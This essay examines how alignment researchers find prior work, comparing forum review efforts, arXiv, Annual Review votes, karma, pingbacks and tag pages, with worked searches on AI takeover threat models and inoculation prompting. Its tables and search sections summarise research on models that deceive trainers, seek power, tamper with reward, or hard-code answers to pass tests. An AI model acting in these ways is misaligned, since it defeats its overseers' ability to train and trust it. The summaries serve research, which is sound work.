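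Authors were eager to take part. Five people answered the request, and each offered at least one of their own posts. One had never received any feedback on the post he offered.

The reviewers hoped to learn how much feedback improves when people treat reviewing as part of their job, whether any alignment researcher can usefully review any other's work, and what kind of review suits the field. They began with *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*. The post they reviewed, by Daniel Kokotajlo, considers what people could do with 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, or a trillion times as much. The reviewers thought its relevance depended mostly on whether such an increase could plausibly happen soon.

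Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers but replied under the review that his post did not assume this and that he didn't believe it. He was using a forecasting method that first estimates how much extra computing power people would need with the knowledge of 2020, and makes its projections separately. An Annual Review organiser later agreed that the reviewers had not described his argument fairly.

So three researchers who were deliberately imitating peer review misread a central assumption, which gives Shah some support. But Kokotajlo corrected them directly below the review, where later readers can see both the mistake and the answer, while many journals keep such correspondence private.

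Perret wrote the second review on LessWrong, about Demski's research agenda "Learning Normativity". Like the first, it summarises the work, identifies its hypotheses and examines its relevance to the field. A reviewer following this structure might mention earlier work under relevance, but doesn't have to look for it.

Shimi, Collman and Perret's *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, which collects the project's posts, describes the project's purpose but not how it ended. The three don't seem to have publicly explained why they stopped, or to have published the guidelines. They may have run out of time, but that is speculation.

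### Wentworth's case for unfinished ideas

Wentworth replied to Shimi's request by defending posts that would do badly under ordinary peer review. He wrote that much of the work on the forums is exploratory, and that its authors are still working out the right concepts and need readers who tolerate incomplete ideas and missing details. He thought the forums did this fairly well and didn't want harsh review to become the default.

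Sometimes, though, an author is confident in a result and wants people to try to find flaws in it. Wentworth suggested letting authors ask for this kind of review and giving more credence to posts that survived it. He offered five of his own posts, including one that claims to capture all the key pieces of what "abstraction" means. Reviewers could look for errors in the proofs, but they could also object that his whole approach was wrong or that a claim was true but useless. Shimi had a similar plan, in which authors could request a review of a polished post and receive a label saying it had passed.

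This seems a good compromise because it reserves scarce reviewers for the posts that later authors are most likely to build on. It could also have filled the gap in Wentworth's own work if a reviewer of the abstraction post had known the machine-learning research on similar questions. But Wentworth did not list "somebody has already done this" among the objections he invited, and a reviewer who only tries to refute a claim may never check whether it is new.

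An exploratory post can also repeat earlier work. Its author can reasonably leave the details unfinished, but if she doesn't say whether she has searched for prior work, readers can't tell whether the idea is new or an old one under a new name.

### Moving posts to arXiv

Some researchers would rather bring forum work closer to academic publishing. A proposal that circulated on the forums in 2022 was to start by posting it on arXiv, the free site where most machine-learning researchers post their papers. Google Scholar indexes arXiv papers, so more people would find the work and could follow its citations. Academics also find it easier to cite a paper than a forum post. A former consultant supported the idea. The evidence summaries they had prepared for government and industry almost always left out anything missing from Google Scholar and similar indexes.

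The effort of submitting to arXiv varied a lot. A mathematician with 28 papers there said that submitting one usually took him less than 15 minutes. Nanda printed his post on modular arithmetic to a PDF and submitted it, but arXiv rejected it. He hired someone for about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system most arXiv authors use, and arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason.

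Turning a post into a paper takes much longer than uploading it. One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post about why people work on the theoretical foundations of agency, then logged 89 hours converting it. A collaborator added another 20 to 60. The collaborator thought the figures, citations and additional writing had substantially improved the piece, but that changing to a scholarly style and struggling with page margins had not. If related work gets written only as part of such a conversion, which here took five to seven times as long as the post, it isn't surprising that many authors skip it.

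The effort can be worthwhile. The same collaborator had helped turn a post about Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops working well once people aim for it) into a paper, which other authors cited seven times in its first year and 50 more times by August 2022. Nobody knows how many citations the post would have received on its own, and unusually useful posts are more likely to become papers.

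But arXiv's moderators don't referee papers, so a paper can appear there without anyone checking whether it overlooks earlier work. The collaborator had once posted a paper there on another subject without realising that Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it, and he later regretted posting it. Moving a post to arXiv makes it easier for later authors to find, but doesn't require its own author to search for earlier work.

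### Paying for reviews

Formal peer review would give authors a stronger reason to look for prior work. One advocate of academic publishing argues that researchers can easily convince themselves they are making progress even when a referee would quickly dismiss their work as a duplicate of something they hadn't read.

A commenter under *Publish or perish*, who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, thought academics should copy the Alignment Forum instead. The commenter argued that waiting for referees slows the exchange of ideas, and that experts share much less of their analysis when they discuss a journal article in private than they would in public comments. The commenter proposed using tags to separate long, rigorous work from quick write-ups. Readers would then know which posts to hold to a higher standard, but someone would still have to check whether those posts met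 it.

In a comment on Habryka's post, another researcher described a journal that might avoid the delays. At existing venues, four months was considered a good turnaround, few reviewers knew alignment, and reviews were often hasty. The proposed journal would pay reviewers, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return initial reviews within two. It would accept a Google document, sparing authors the formatting work they faced with arXiv. Reviewers would fill in structured forms, which could include a field for the nearest earlier result.

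Paying reviewers would address Shah's concern about time if the people who know the literature accepted the money. But the journal also needs organisers. Another participant in the discussion had heard several people suggest alignment journals or conferences, but none had happened, mostly because those people were busy and didn't know how to do it well. The person who had complained about missing references opposed a separate journal because it would divide readers' attention, and wanted to fund reviews on the existing forums instead.

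A references section would need no money or reviewers. LessWrong could ask anyone publishing a research post to name the closest earlier work they know of, or to say that they haven't looked. Some authors would fill it in carelessly, but a reader who knows the field could correct a short list in a minute. If an author said they hadn't looked, readers would know not to assume the result is new.

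## Whether review winners differ from posts with high karma or many citations

If the Review mainly canonizes popular posts, its winners should mostly be the posts that already had the most karma and the most links. The posts of 2022 suit this test because Raemon published his table of pingbacks on 16 December 2023, before the team announced the winners in February 2024, so winning can't have caused any of the links he counted.

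### Popular posts and cited posts

A post's karma is sometimes a poor guide to how often it is cited. In *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, "It's Probably Not Lithium", which argues against a theory that lithium contamination causes obesity, has 441 karma but only 5 pingbacks. Evan Hubinger's "How likely is deceptive alignment?", about how likely training is to produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, has 101 karma and 47 pingbacks. Many people enjoy a careful argument about diet, but few of them write about diet on LessWrong, whereas anyone writing there about deceptive models has a reason to link to Hubinger's post.

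Raemon's post comes with a spreadsheet that counts links by other authors separately. It shows that 13 of the links to Hubinger's post came from Hubinger. Only 9 of the 37 links to the third part of the series on brain-like AI are by other people, and all 28 links to "Notes on Resolve", a post with 9 karma, are by its own author. Links by other authors are therefore a better measure of whether a post helped anyone else than total links.

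The spreadsheet's totals are typically one higher than those in the published table, probably because Raemon's own post links to every post it lists. Adding one to every count doesn't change the order.

### Twenty cited posts and the vote

The table below lists the 20 posts of 2022 that received the most links from other authors, along with their karma in December 2023 and their final place according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The numbers in brackets rank the 20 posts against one another. Tied posts share the average of their ranks, so the two with 367 karma, in places 4 and 5, both get 4.5.

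| Post | Karma | Links by others | Place in the Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | 870 (1) | 157 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Simulators | 612 (3) | 123 (2) | 15 (7) |
| A central AI alignment problem | 273 (11) | 90 (3) | 43 (12) |
| Without specific countermeasures | 367 (4.5) | 84 (4) | 10 (5) |
| MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy | 334 (7) | 73 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Reward is not the optimization target | 341 (6) | 46 (6) | 5 (4) |
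| Just Retarget The Search | 167 (14) | 43 (7.5) | 40 (10) |
| The shard theory of human values | 238 (12) | 43 (7.5) | 49 (13) |
| A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking | 367 (4.5) | 42 (9.5) | 31 (8) |
| Why Agent Foundations? | 285 (9) | 42 (9.5) | 42 (11) |
| How likely is deceptive alignment? | 101 (19) | 35 (11) | – (18.5) |
| On how various plans miss the hard bits | 292 (8) | 34 (12) | 14 (6) |
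| Causal Scrubbing | 195 (13) | 31 (13) | 34 (9) |
| Mysteries of mode collapse | 279 (10) | 30 (14) | 97 (14) |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | 117 (18) | 29 (15) | – (18.5) |
| Shard Theory: An Overview | 157 (15) | 28 (16.5) | – (18.5) |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | 862 (2) | 28 (16.5) | 3 (3) |
| A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability | 124 (17) | 26 (18) | 112 (15) |
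| A transparency and interpretability tech tree | 148 (16) | 25 (19.5) | 115 (16) |
| How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment | 87 (20) | 25 (19.5) | – (18.5) |

Four of the posts, including Hubinger's, are missing from the results page, which ranks only the 161 of 168 posts in the final vote that ended with a positive total. The missing posts most likely dropped out because nobody reviewed them, and they are tied for last in this comparison.

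Thirteen of the 20 posts finished in the review's top 50. The six posts with less than 160 karma all missed it, and so did one of the 14 with more, "Mysteries of mode collapse". Links were also a fairly good guide, since the ten posts with the most links all made the top 50, but only three of the other ten did.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put everything in the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For each post, take the difference *d* between its two ranks and square it. Then add up the squares and put the total into

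ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of posts. With 20 posts, the bottom of the fraction is 20 × 399 = 7,980.

Hubinger's post ranks 19th by karma and 11th by links, so *d* is 8 and *d*² is 64. For karma and links, the squares for all 20 posts add up to 488, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 488)/7,980 = 0.63. For karma and the Review, they add up to 135.5, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 135.5)/7,980 = 0.90. For links and the Review, they add up to 490, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 490)/7,980 = 0.63. An exact correction for ties leaves all three figures the same to two decimal places.

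| Measures compared | All 20 posts | Only the 16 with a place in the Review | Without "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karma and links | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Karma and the Review | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Links and the Review | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

On this evidence, the review vote matched karma more closely than it matched links from later authors. The sample is small, though, and the last column shows how much one post can affect the result. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", has the second most karma in the table but relatively few links. Leaving it out roughly halves the gap between karma and links as predictors of the vote.

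The comparison also probably understates how well links predict place in the Review. The posts were sampled because other people linked to them, so none has few links, and restricting a measure's range usually makes it look like a weaker predictor. Choosing posts by karma has the same effect on karma. Among the 20 posts of 2022 with the most karma, the correlation between karma and place in the Review is only 0.38. Neither 0.90 nor 0.38 describes all the posts in the vote. Karma seems to be good at separating winning posts from the rest, but much worse at predicting the order among the most popular posts.

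Links can also come from critics. Some links to "AGI Ruin" are in posts that dispute it, and "Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem" presumably argues against shard theory. Such links are still useful for finding related work, because an author needs to know about a post that many people have felt they had to answer, even if they answered that it was wrong.

A commenter on *2018 Review* calculated a Pearson correlation of 0.355 between karma and vote totals for all 75 posts in the first Review. It rose to 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author's conduct. The correlation was therefore modest in at least one of the two years for which Habryka reported "little correlation". This supports his point that the vote contained information that karma lacked, but not the idea that the two were unrelated.

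### The 50 posts with the most karma

The 20 posts above are all about AI, and readers of most winning posts don't judge them by how often other people link to them. A simpler test is to take the 50 posts of 2022 with the most karma and count how many the voters put in their top 50. The karma totals come from LessWrong's list as of December 2025.

Of the 50 high-karma posts, 31 won. Fifty posts picked at random from that year's 5,330 would on average include fewer than one winner. But most posts never reach the final vote, so it's fairer to compare only those that did. Among these, 31 of the 41 high-karma posts won (76%), about five times the rate for the other posts, of which 19 of 127 won (15%).

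The overlap with karma is even stronger at the top of the ranking, where the first twelve posts in the Review are all among the 50 with the most karma. The thirteenth, Alex Turner's "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems", had only 115 karma in December 2023. It is the best example in the 2022 results of voters ranking a technical post highly when it ranked much lower by karma.

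Nineteen of the winners were not on the karma list, so the Review's results do not simply repeat that list. They include "Causal Scrubbing", about a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a model, and "Nonprofit Boards are Weird". Raemon's data include the karma of eight of the 19 at the time of the vote, which ranged from 115 to 240. These eight posts were moderately popular, and none was as obscure as the invented post about a fix for over-refusal, which has 11 karma.

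High karma didn't guarantee a win. Ten of the popular posts lost in the vote, including the lithium post, which came 55th. The other nine never reached the vote, and LessWrong's list shows no reviews for any of them. One was Ajeya Cotra's two-year update on her AI forecasts, which had 19 links by other authors in December 2023. Voters had no chance to judge these nine, so their absence from Best of LessWrong isn't evidence about their quality.

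The overlap of 31 may be slightly too high, because posts can gain karma after winning, and a few winners near the bottom of the list may have got onto it that way. The figure also covers only one year.

Commenters on the first Review offered two explanations for the link between karma and votes. The qualities that make people upvote a post when it appears may also make them vote for it a year later. Alternatively, popular posts may get more votes because they stay on the front page longer, so more people read them, and members vote on what they have read. The figures can't be used to separate the two explanations, and both are probably true.

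An accident in the first Review shows that visibility affects how many people vote on a post. For half of the voting period, the software listed the posts with the fewest nominations first instead of shuffling them. The team estimated that 15–30% more people voted on the 15 or so posts at the top than on the rest. If position on the voting page matters that much, years of greater exposure on the site could matter at least as much.

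There is less evidence for the claim that insiders decide who wins. Under *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), Raemon compared the votes of members with at least 1,000 karma with everyone's votes. He found no major differences in which posts made the top ten, and for the posts of 2019 he had found none in the top 40 to 50. The clearest disagreement was over first place in 2020. Voters as a whole chose a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid, while established members chose a draft report on AI timelines. These comparisons suggest that established members and newcomers mostly like the same posts, but they don't settle whether the newer weights by strong vote power change the results.

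Review results differ more when only specialists' votes count. When the team counted only the votes of Alignment Forum members on the posts of 2018, "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" moved into the top ten. It asks whether the smallest circuit that does a job could still contain a part with goals of its own. An author working on alignment would probably get more from this kind of ranking than from the combined one, which ranks technical posts alongside essays on sleep and nonprofit boards.

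The Review also missed some of the valuable but overlooked posts that Raemon was looking for. He published his table during the Review, so members could have used it to find posts worth nominating or reviewing. Four of the 20 most cited posts had less than 125 karma: Hubinger's post, the longlist of theories of impact, and the posts on externalized reasoning and conceptual alignment. The longlist came 112th in the results, and the other three are missing from them. Sorting the year's posts by links from other authors would have put all four near the top.

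### How surveys did

Agenda surveys, which can lead an author to many earlier works at once, have not done very well in the Review.

Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey had 411 karma and 23 pingbacks in Raemon's table, none of them from its own authors. It ranked twelfth by karma on LessWrong's list but narrowly missed Best of LessWrong. "Threat Model Literature Review", which covers accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, had 73 karma and 13 pingbacks, well above the lithium post's 5, but doesn't appear in the results.

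Other years give a similar picture:

| Posts from | Agenda survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Larks's review | Among the ten highest-ranked AI posts |
| 2021 | Larks's review; Nanda's overview | Neither in the ranking |
| 2022 | Larsen and Lifland's survey | 56th |
| 2023 | First shallow review | 46th |

The row for 2021 comes from *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), which ranks the 149 posts that received a review, out of 452 nominated. The shallow review of 2023 is the only one of the series known to have reached a top 50. None of the 49 summaries of 2024 winners available on LessWrong describes an agenda survey, so that year's shallow review was apparently not among the winners. The 2025 edition will be eligible in the next Review.

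A survey could rank well in the review and still be left out of the books. Raemon explained in 2022 that the team filled the books by going down the ranking until they ran out of room, skipping posts that didn't suit a book. His example was Larks's yearly review, which he called "always crazy long" and not very relevant to people three years later. A printed list of what each organisation was doing in 2018 would indeed have been of little use to someone who bought the book in 2020.

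But the remark also explains why surveys are at a disadvantage in the Review as a whole. A survey is most useful in its first few months, but voters judge it when it is at least a year old and often has a successor. Voters asking whether a post has stood the test of time can reasonably give a low score to a survey that helped hundreds of people while it was current. A low ranking is therefore weak evidence that a survey was bad, and Best of LessWrong is a poor place to look for the latest one.

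Voters seem to prefer a close study of one research programme to a broad survey. In the 2023 Review, "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques", which examines the programme Wentworth works on, came 14th, 32 places above the shallow review (*Voting Results for the 2023 Review*). Such a study goes out of date more slowly, and it gives an author more of what she needs for a related-work section if her question falls within the programme.

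Two other posts in the table of 20 help readers navigate a subject. The longlist collects reasons why interpretability might matter, and the tech tree shows which advances might lead to which others. Each had about as many links by other authors as Larsen and Lifland's survey, and they ranked 112th and 115th. Perhaps people link to such posts because they are useful, but don't consider them great intellectual achievements. Three posts are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, pingbacks are better than votes for finding posts that organise a field.

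### What winning does to a post

Measuring the effect of winning requires counting links made after the vote. Simply comparing winners with losers wouldn't be enough, because the qualities that win votes also attract links.

Changes in karma since the vote illustrate the problem. Raemon's data include the December 2023 karma of 21 of the 50 high-karma posts. By December 2025, the 16 winners among those 21 had gained an average of 17 karma, and the other five had gained an average of 3. The winners' page may have brought the winners new readers, or posts that people still admire after a year may keep getting upvotes anyway.

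Comparing posts that finished close together is more informative. "Why Agent Foundations?" came 42nd and gained 15 karma, and "A central AI alignment problem" came 43rd and gained 9. The lithium post came 55th and gained 1, and Larsen and Lifland's survey came 56th and gained 2. We would expect this pattern if the page makes a difference, but these are four posts on very different subjects, and one is a survey that was going out of date.

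The same comparison with links, over many more posts, would give a much better answer. One could take the posts ranked 41 to 50 and 51 to 60 each year, count the links to each post by other authors in the year before it could appear on Best of LessWrong and in the year after, and compare the change in the two groups. If the average number of new links a year fell from 6 to 5 for posts just above the cutoff and from 6 to 3 for those just below, both groups would be getting fewer links, as old posts do, but each winner would apparently be getting about 2 more links a year than it would have without the page.

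The comparison should use the change in each post's link count after the vote, not the total, because later totals would mostly reflect differences that already existed. For example, the shard theory post came 49th and had 43 links by others before the vote, while the lithium post came 55th and had 5. The count should also exclude pages that only list Review results, since these link to posts whether or not anyone found them useful.

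The method works only if luck decides which posts finish just above the cutoff. Pace estimated the noise in the first ranking at about ten places, but posts in later reviews received more votes. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 333 members cast 5,007 votes on 168 posts, or about 30 per post. With less noise, a narrower band of perhaps five places on each side of the cutoff would be safer, though it would contain fewer posts. It would also help to check for a sudden drop in scores at the cutoff, because voters do not consider posts on either side of a large drop equally good. Raemon looked for such drops in the 2020 results and thought there might be one at number 53.

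The earliest Reviews are unsuitable for comparing posts just above and below the cutoff. The books took roughly the top 40 to 50 posts, so the cutoff wasn't sharp, and their readers had already seen many of the winners by the time the web page appeared. The posts from 2021 to 2023 are better because they never appeared in a book and at least a year has passed since each group of winners went on the page. Taking ten posts on each side of the cutoff for three years gives 60 posts. Many will be about subjects that people seldom link to, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

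Nobody appears to have published this comparison, though the LessWrong team has all the data and Raemon produced his table with a single database query. It would measure only the effect of narrowly making the top 50. A post in first place, which the team announces and people discuss, could gain far more. But if the posts in 48th and 49th place later receive more pingbacks than those just below the cutoff, an author should treat a winner's later pingbacks as partly a result of the prize.

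## What an author finds when searching with each tool

Votes and links show which posts people value, but only a search shows whether an author with a particular question would find the earlier work on it. The two worked searches below cover threat models for AI takeover, an older subject that people mostly discuss in essays, and inoculation prompting, a training method that got its name in October 2025. They only illustrate how the tools succeed and fail, since another pair of subjects could give very different figures.

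### Threat models for AI takeover

A threat model is a story of how a particular risk plays out. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a forum post of 1 November 2022, summarises ten such stories about AI and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. One of the ten is an idea of Shah's that had no earlier public write-up. The other nine come from eight works, because two are halves of a single post by Christiano. An author writing on the subject ought to find all eight.

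The matching LessWrong tag page is *Threat Models (AI)*, which had about 100 posts on 12 September 2026. The table gives each work's position on that page and its final rank in the Annual Review. The ranks come from the team's *2019 Review* (2021), *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024).

| Work | Form | How things go wrong | Position on the tag page | Place in the Review |
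|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, "What failure looks like" | Post | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, or learn to seek influence | 2 | 1 (2019) |
| Critch, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" | Post | Automated companies compete until they use up what people need to live | 5 | 20 (2021) |
| Cotra, "Without specific countermeasures" | Post | A model trained on human feedback learns to deceive its trainers | 13 | 10 (2022) |
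| Soares, "A central AI alignment problem" | Post | Abilities leap ahead and alignment methods stop working | 22 | 43 (2022) |
| Ngo, "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective" | Post | Models too capable to supervise turn to seeking power | – | 93 (2022) |
| Hubinger, "How likely is deceptive alignment?" | Post | Training favours models that only pretend to share its goal | – | – |
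| Carlsmith, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" | Report | Systems that plan and understand their situation seek power over people | – | – |
| Cohen and others, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" | Paper | An agent tampers with the sensor that delivers its reward | – | – |

Christiano's first place is among voters with at least 1,000 karma.

The tag page and Best of LessWrong list the same four of the eight works, a recall of 50%, so an author who checks both finds no more of the eight than she would from either alone. All four are forum posts, so each tool's recall on the six forum posts is 67%. Neither tool lists the report or the paper.

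This suggests that tags don't make up for what the Review leaves out. Hubinger's post is the clearest example. Later authors often linked to it, but it dropped out of the Review. Four years after it appeared, it still wasn't on the threat-models page, though any user could have added the tag in a few seconds.

But the tag page lists little-known posts that bear directly on the subject. "Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios", with 32 karma, is seventh, one place below "AGI Ruin", which has more than a thousand. "Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios" is third with 79. Both date from 2021, so the compilers of the literature review could have included them, but they may have left them off their list of eight only because they had different aims. A commenter on the review said it also omitted a threat model that the commenter had written and seldom linked to. A recall of 50% measures agreement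 with the compilers' selection, which they didn't claim was complete.

How much an author finds on the tag page also depends on how far down she reads and whether she follows links. The first five titles include two of the eight works, the first 13 include three, and the first 22 include four. None of the other four works is among the roughly 80 titles below that. The literature review itself is 72nd, where few people will get to it, but its companion post, "Clarifying AI X-risk", is 15th and links to it. An author who opens the companion post and follows that link reaches all eight works.

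An author searching Best of LessWrong would have to look through several hundred titles, which span every subject the site covers. She might also look in the wrong category, since LessWrong filed Critch's post under "optimization" rather than AI.

### Surveys and an academic reading list

An annual survey is the wrong tool for this question. The 2025 shallow review covers work from the year ending 30 November 2025, and all eight items on the list date from 2022 or earlier. Its recall is therefore zero, because of the survey's design rather than a mistake by its compilers.

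Larsen and Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* is the agenda survey closest in date to the literature review. It sorts research by group, so an author would have to infer a threat model from what each group is trying to prevent. The survey links to Nanda's overview, which has a part about threat models, but Nanda published that part in December 2021. It could have covered at most half the list, because the posts by Cotra, Soares, Ngo and Hubinger all came out in 2022.

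An academic source finds some of the works that the forum tools miss. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, names seven earlier examples of threat modelling. Three are on the list of eight: Cotra's post, Carlsmith's report and the paper that Ngo's post became. Its recall is only 38%, lower than the tag page's, but two of the three are new to an author coming from LessWrong. With both sources, she has six of the eight and lacks only Hubinger's post and the paper by Cohen and his co-authors.

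The agenda also names a 2014 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the literature review doesn't summarise. Neither community's list fully covers the other's, so an author who wants to know whether her story is new needs at least one source from each. Here, checking the second source meant reading only one sentence.

### Inoculation prompting

Suppose a company trains a model on solutions to coding problems, but many of the solutions cheat by writing in the answers that the tests expect. Ordinary training would teach the model to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the trainers change each training prompt so that it asks for the cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar, Azarbal and colleagues (2025), who explain the method on Anthropic's alignment blog, add an instruction to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". When the model later gets a coding problem without that instruction, it cheats less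 than it would have after ordinary training.

In an even simpler example, Tan, Woodruff, Warncke and colleagues train a model on answers that are always in Spanish and capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction is removed after training, the model answers in English but still uses capitals. The instruction accounts for the Spanish, so the model learns only the capitals as a general behavior.

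The natural place to look up the subject is the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, whose entry on it listed three outputs as of 31 December 2025. LessWrong appears to have no tag for it. Best of LessWrong doesn't include posts from 2025 yet, because voters won't judge them until the next Review.

The table compares the entry with seven works on the method, including the entry's own three.

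| Work | Date | Form | In the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming" | 2025 | Paper | Yes |
| "Inoculation Prompting", by Tan and others | October 2025 | Paper | Yes |
| "Inoculation Prompting", by Wichers and others | October 2025 | Paper | Yes |
| "Inoculation Adapters" | June 2026 | Paper | No |
| "Don't Inoculate Everything" | September 2026 | Paper | No |
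| "Inoculate Everything" | 2026 | Forum posts | No |
| "Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation" | 2026 | Paper | No |

The entry has three of the seven, or 43%. It lacks three papers and a pair of forum posts, all from after the survey's closing date. Because three of the seven came from the entry in the first place, the figure shows how quickly the entry went out of date, not how much the compilers missed during their own year. Checking what they missed would take an independent list, such as the related-work section of one of the 2026 papers.

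They seem to have missed something. The LessWrong version of the review counts four outputs under this heading, one more than the website version. The subtitle of *Inoculation Adapters* includes "selective generalization", a phrase that also begins the title of a 2025 paper. The review lists that paper only under emergent misalignment, so an author who reads only this entry won't see it.

The entry's "some names" field lists Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who worked on the recontextualization paper. Neither is an author of the two papers that named the method, so a reader who wants to ask about those papers has to get names from the list of outputs.

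### A project that would repeat earlier work

Because of the missing works, an author who reads the entry in October 2026 might mistake an existing question for a new one. If she wonders whether the unwanted habit is really gone, or whether some other prompt could bring it back, she will find no critiques in the entry and no mention of the question.

The 2025 papers had already raised this issue. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an inoculating instruction, then instructed it at test time, "You write secure code". This brought back the broad misbehaviour that the inoculation was meant to prevent. They called the result surprising and asked for more research. Small changes in wording also mattered. Instructions that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented the misbehaviour, while ones that mentioned being "evil" worked less well.

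By late 2026 several groups had begun studying this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. The strongest prompts put the model in an internal state close to its state during the inoculated training, and this closeness predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but it answers part of the imagined author's question, and she would want to start from it.

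*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, tries to limit the problem during training. The researchers add the inoculating instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. They split the clean examples about equally among four other kinds of prompt: neutral ones, unrelated statements, and two kinds that negate the instruction. According to the subtitle, this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour and preserves the wanted traits.

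*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) shows how knowing the nearest earlier result can help an author. Wichers and colleagues had reported that an instruction inoculates better if it draws out more of the bad behaviour from the model before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. The later researchers therefore checked their own instructions and found that many did not draw out the behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. They generated ten rewordings and kept the best, which told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor. Without the earlier paper, they might have blamed the method when the prompt was at fault.

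### Searching by title

A title search for "threat model" finds none of the eight works on AI takeover. But a title search for "inoculation" or "inoculate" finds six of the seven works on inoculation, all except the recontextualization paper.

The comparison overstates how well title search works for inoculation, because a work that uses another name for the method is less likely to be on the list. A full-text search would also do better than a title search on threat models. Still, the contrast makes sense, because two teams that released papers on the same day agreed on a name and announced it in a joint LessWrong post, and later authors adopted it. People wrote essays about AI takeover over several years, often before they thought of themselves as contributing to one subject, and nobody coordinated the titles.

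A search engine may be enough for a new method with an agreed name, and it will find this month's papers, which a yearly survey can't. An author needs human sorting more when the earlier work goes under many names. The shallow review's entry provided that sorting for the recontextualization paper, and the tag page provided it for half of the older list.

Even an agreed name can cause trouble. The two October papers have the same title up to the colon, so a shortened reference doesn't identify either one. Tan and colleagues also changed their subtitle for the 2026 conference where they presented the paper. They replaced the claim that the method "can suppress" traits at test time with the weaker claim that it can reduce their expression. The entry still had the old subtitle at the end of 2025, so an author who copies it would cite the right paper but repeat the stronger claim.

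### Following links

Tracing citations worked well for threat models once there was a good starting point. The literature review's pingbacks show about 30 later pages that link to it, the most recent from July 2026. One is "Cheat sheet of AI X-risk", an obscure post from June 2023 with 19 karma. Its title suggests that it is about threat models, but the tag page doesn't list it, so an author who relied on the tag alone would miss it.

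Many of the other links are less useful. Four posts appear twice because they are on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, three links are in comments, and one is in Raemon's list of pingback counts. Others are in posts about careers or personal preparation for disasters, probably as background for readers. An author has to sort through these, but can read 30 titles in a few minutes.

Following links backwards from a post, such as Hubinger's, can't find work that nobody in the chain has cited, and authors on these forums often leave out their predecessors. A tag can help find such work because it can connect two posts whose authors had never heard of each other.

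### Asking a language model

Language models may help an author find earlier works that use a different name for her idea. She can describe the idea in a paragraph and ask for works with the same content. Such a search might well find Carlsmith's report and Hubinger's post, since both are plainly about how AI could come to threaten people and neither uses the expected label.

The shallow review's trouble with omissions and false titles is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's answer. An author can catch a false reference by opening it and checking the work against the model's description. Omissions are harder to catch because a fluent list of real papers can leave out a relevant one without any sign that it is missing.

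She can get some idea of a model's recall by testing it on a subject she has read widely about, preferably a narrow one for which nobody has published a list of works. The eight works on AI takeover would make a poor test for a model that can search the web, because it could find the literature review and copy the list. That would answer her question but wouldn't test the model's recall.

### Shared terms and recorded criticism

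The wiki text above the threat-models tag is only a few lines long. *Threat Models (AI)*, by Dougherty, Pfau and others, repeats a definition from Shah, in which a threat model ideally combines a development model, which explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence, with a risk model, which explains how it leads to existential catastrophe. On 17 November 2025 the text listed no works and included no criticism, but it referred readers to a neighbouring page on concrete stories of AI risk, which may list some of the missing works.

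An author can use this short definition in her related work section to say, for example, that her story has the same risk model as Cotra's but assumes a different way of building the system. The literature review uses it to criticize Carlsmith's report, which it says has no development model and so doesn't explain how the dangerous systems come about.

The literature review lists weaknesses in much more depth than any search result. Carlsmith estimates the risk by splitting it into six claims and multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 5% by 2070. The reviewers suspect that this method pushes the answer down, because people seldom give any claim a probability near 100%. For example, assigning 90% to each of six almost certain claims gives a product of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. It helps to know this objection before using the same method.

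The reviewers remark that Cotra's post may already cover what Ngo's does and is better written, which helps a reader with time for only one of them choose. They say Soares's post relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution and gives little direct argument for its central claim.

Authors can also reply to reviews. The reviewers criticized the paper by Cohen and his co-authors for explicitly leaving supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, out of its argument. One of the paper's authors replied that this is hardly a weakness if supervised learning is unlikely to be an existential threat. The reviewers explained that they had judged each work by how much it helped them choose research projects, and added a note saying so at the top of the post. A later author can read the objection and the reply together and judge the objection for herself.

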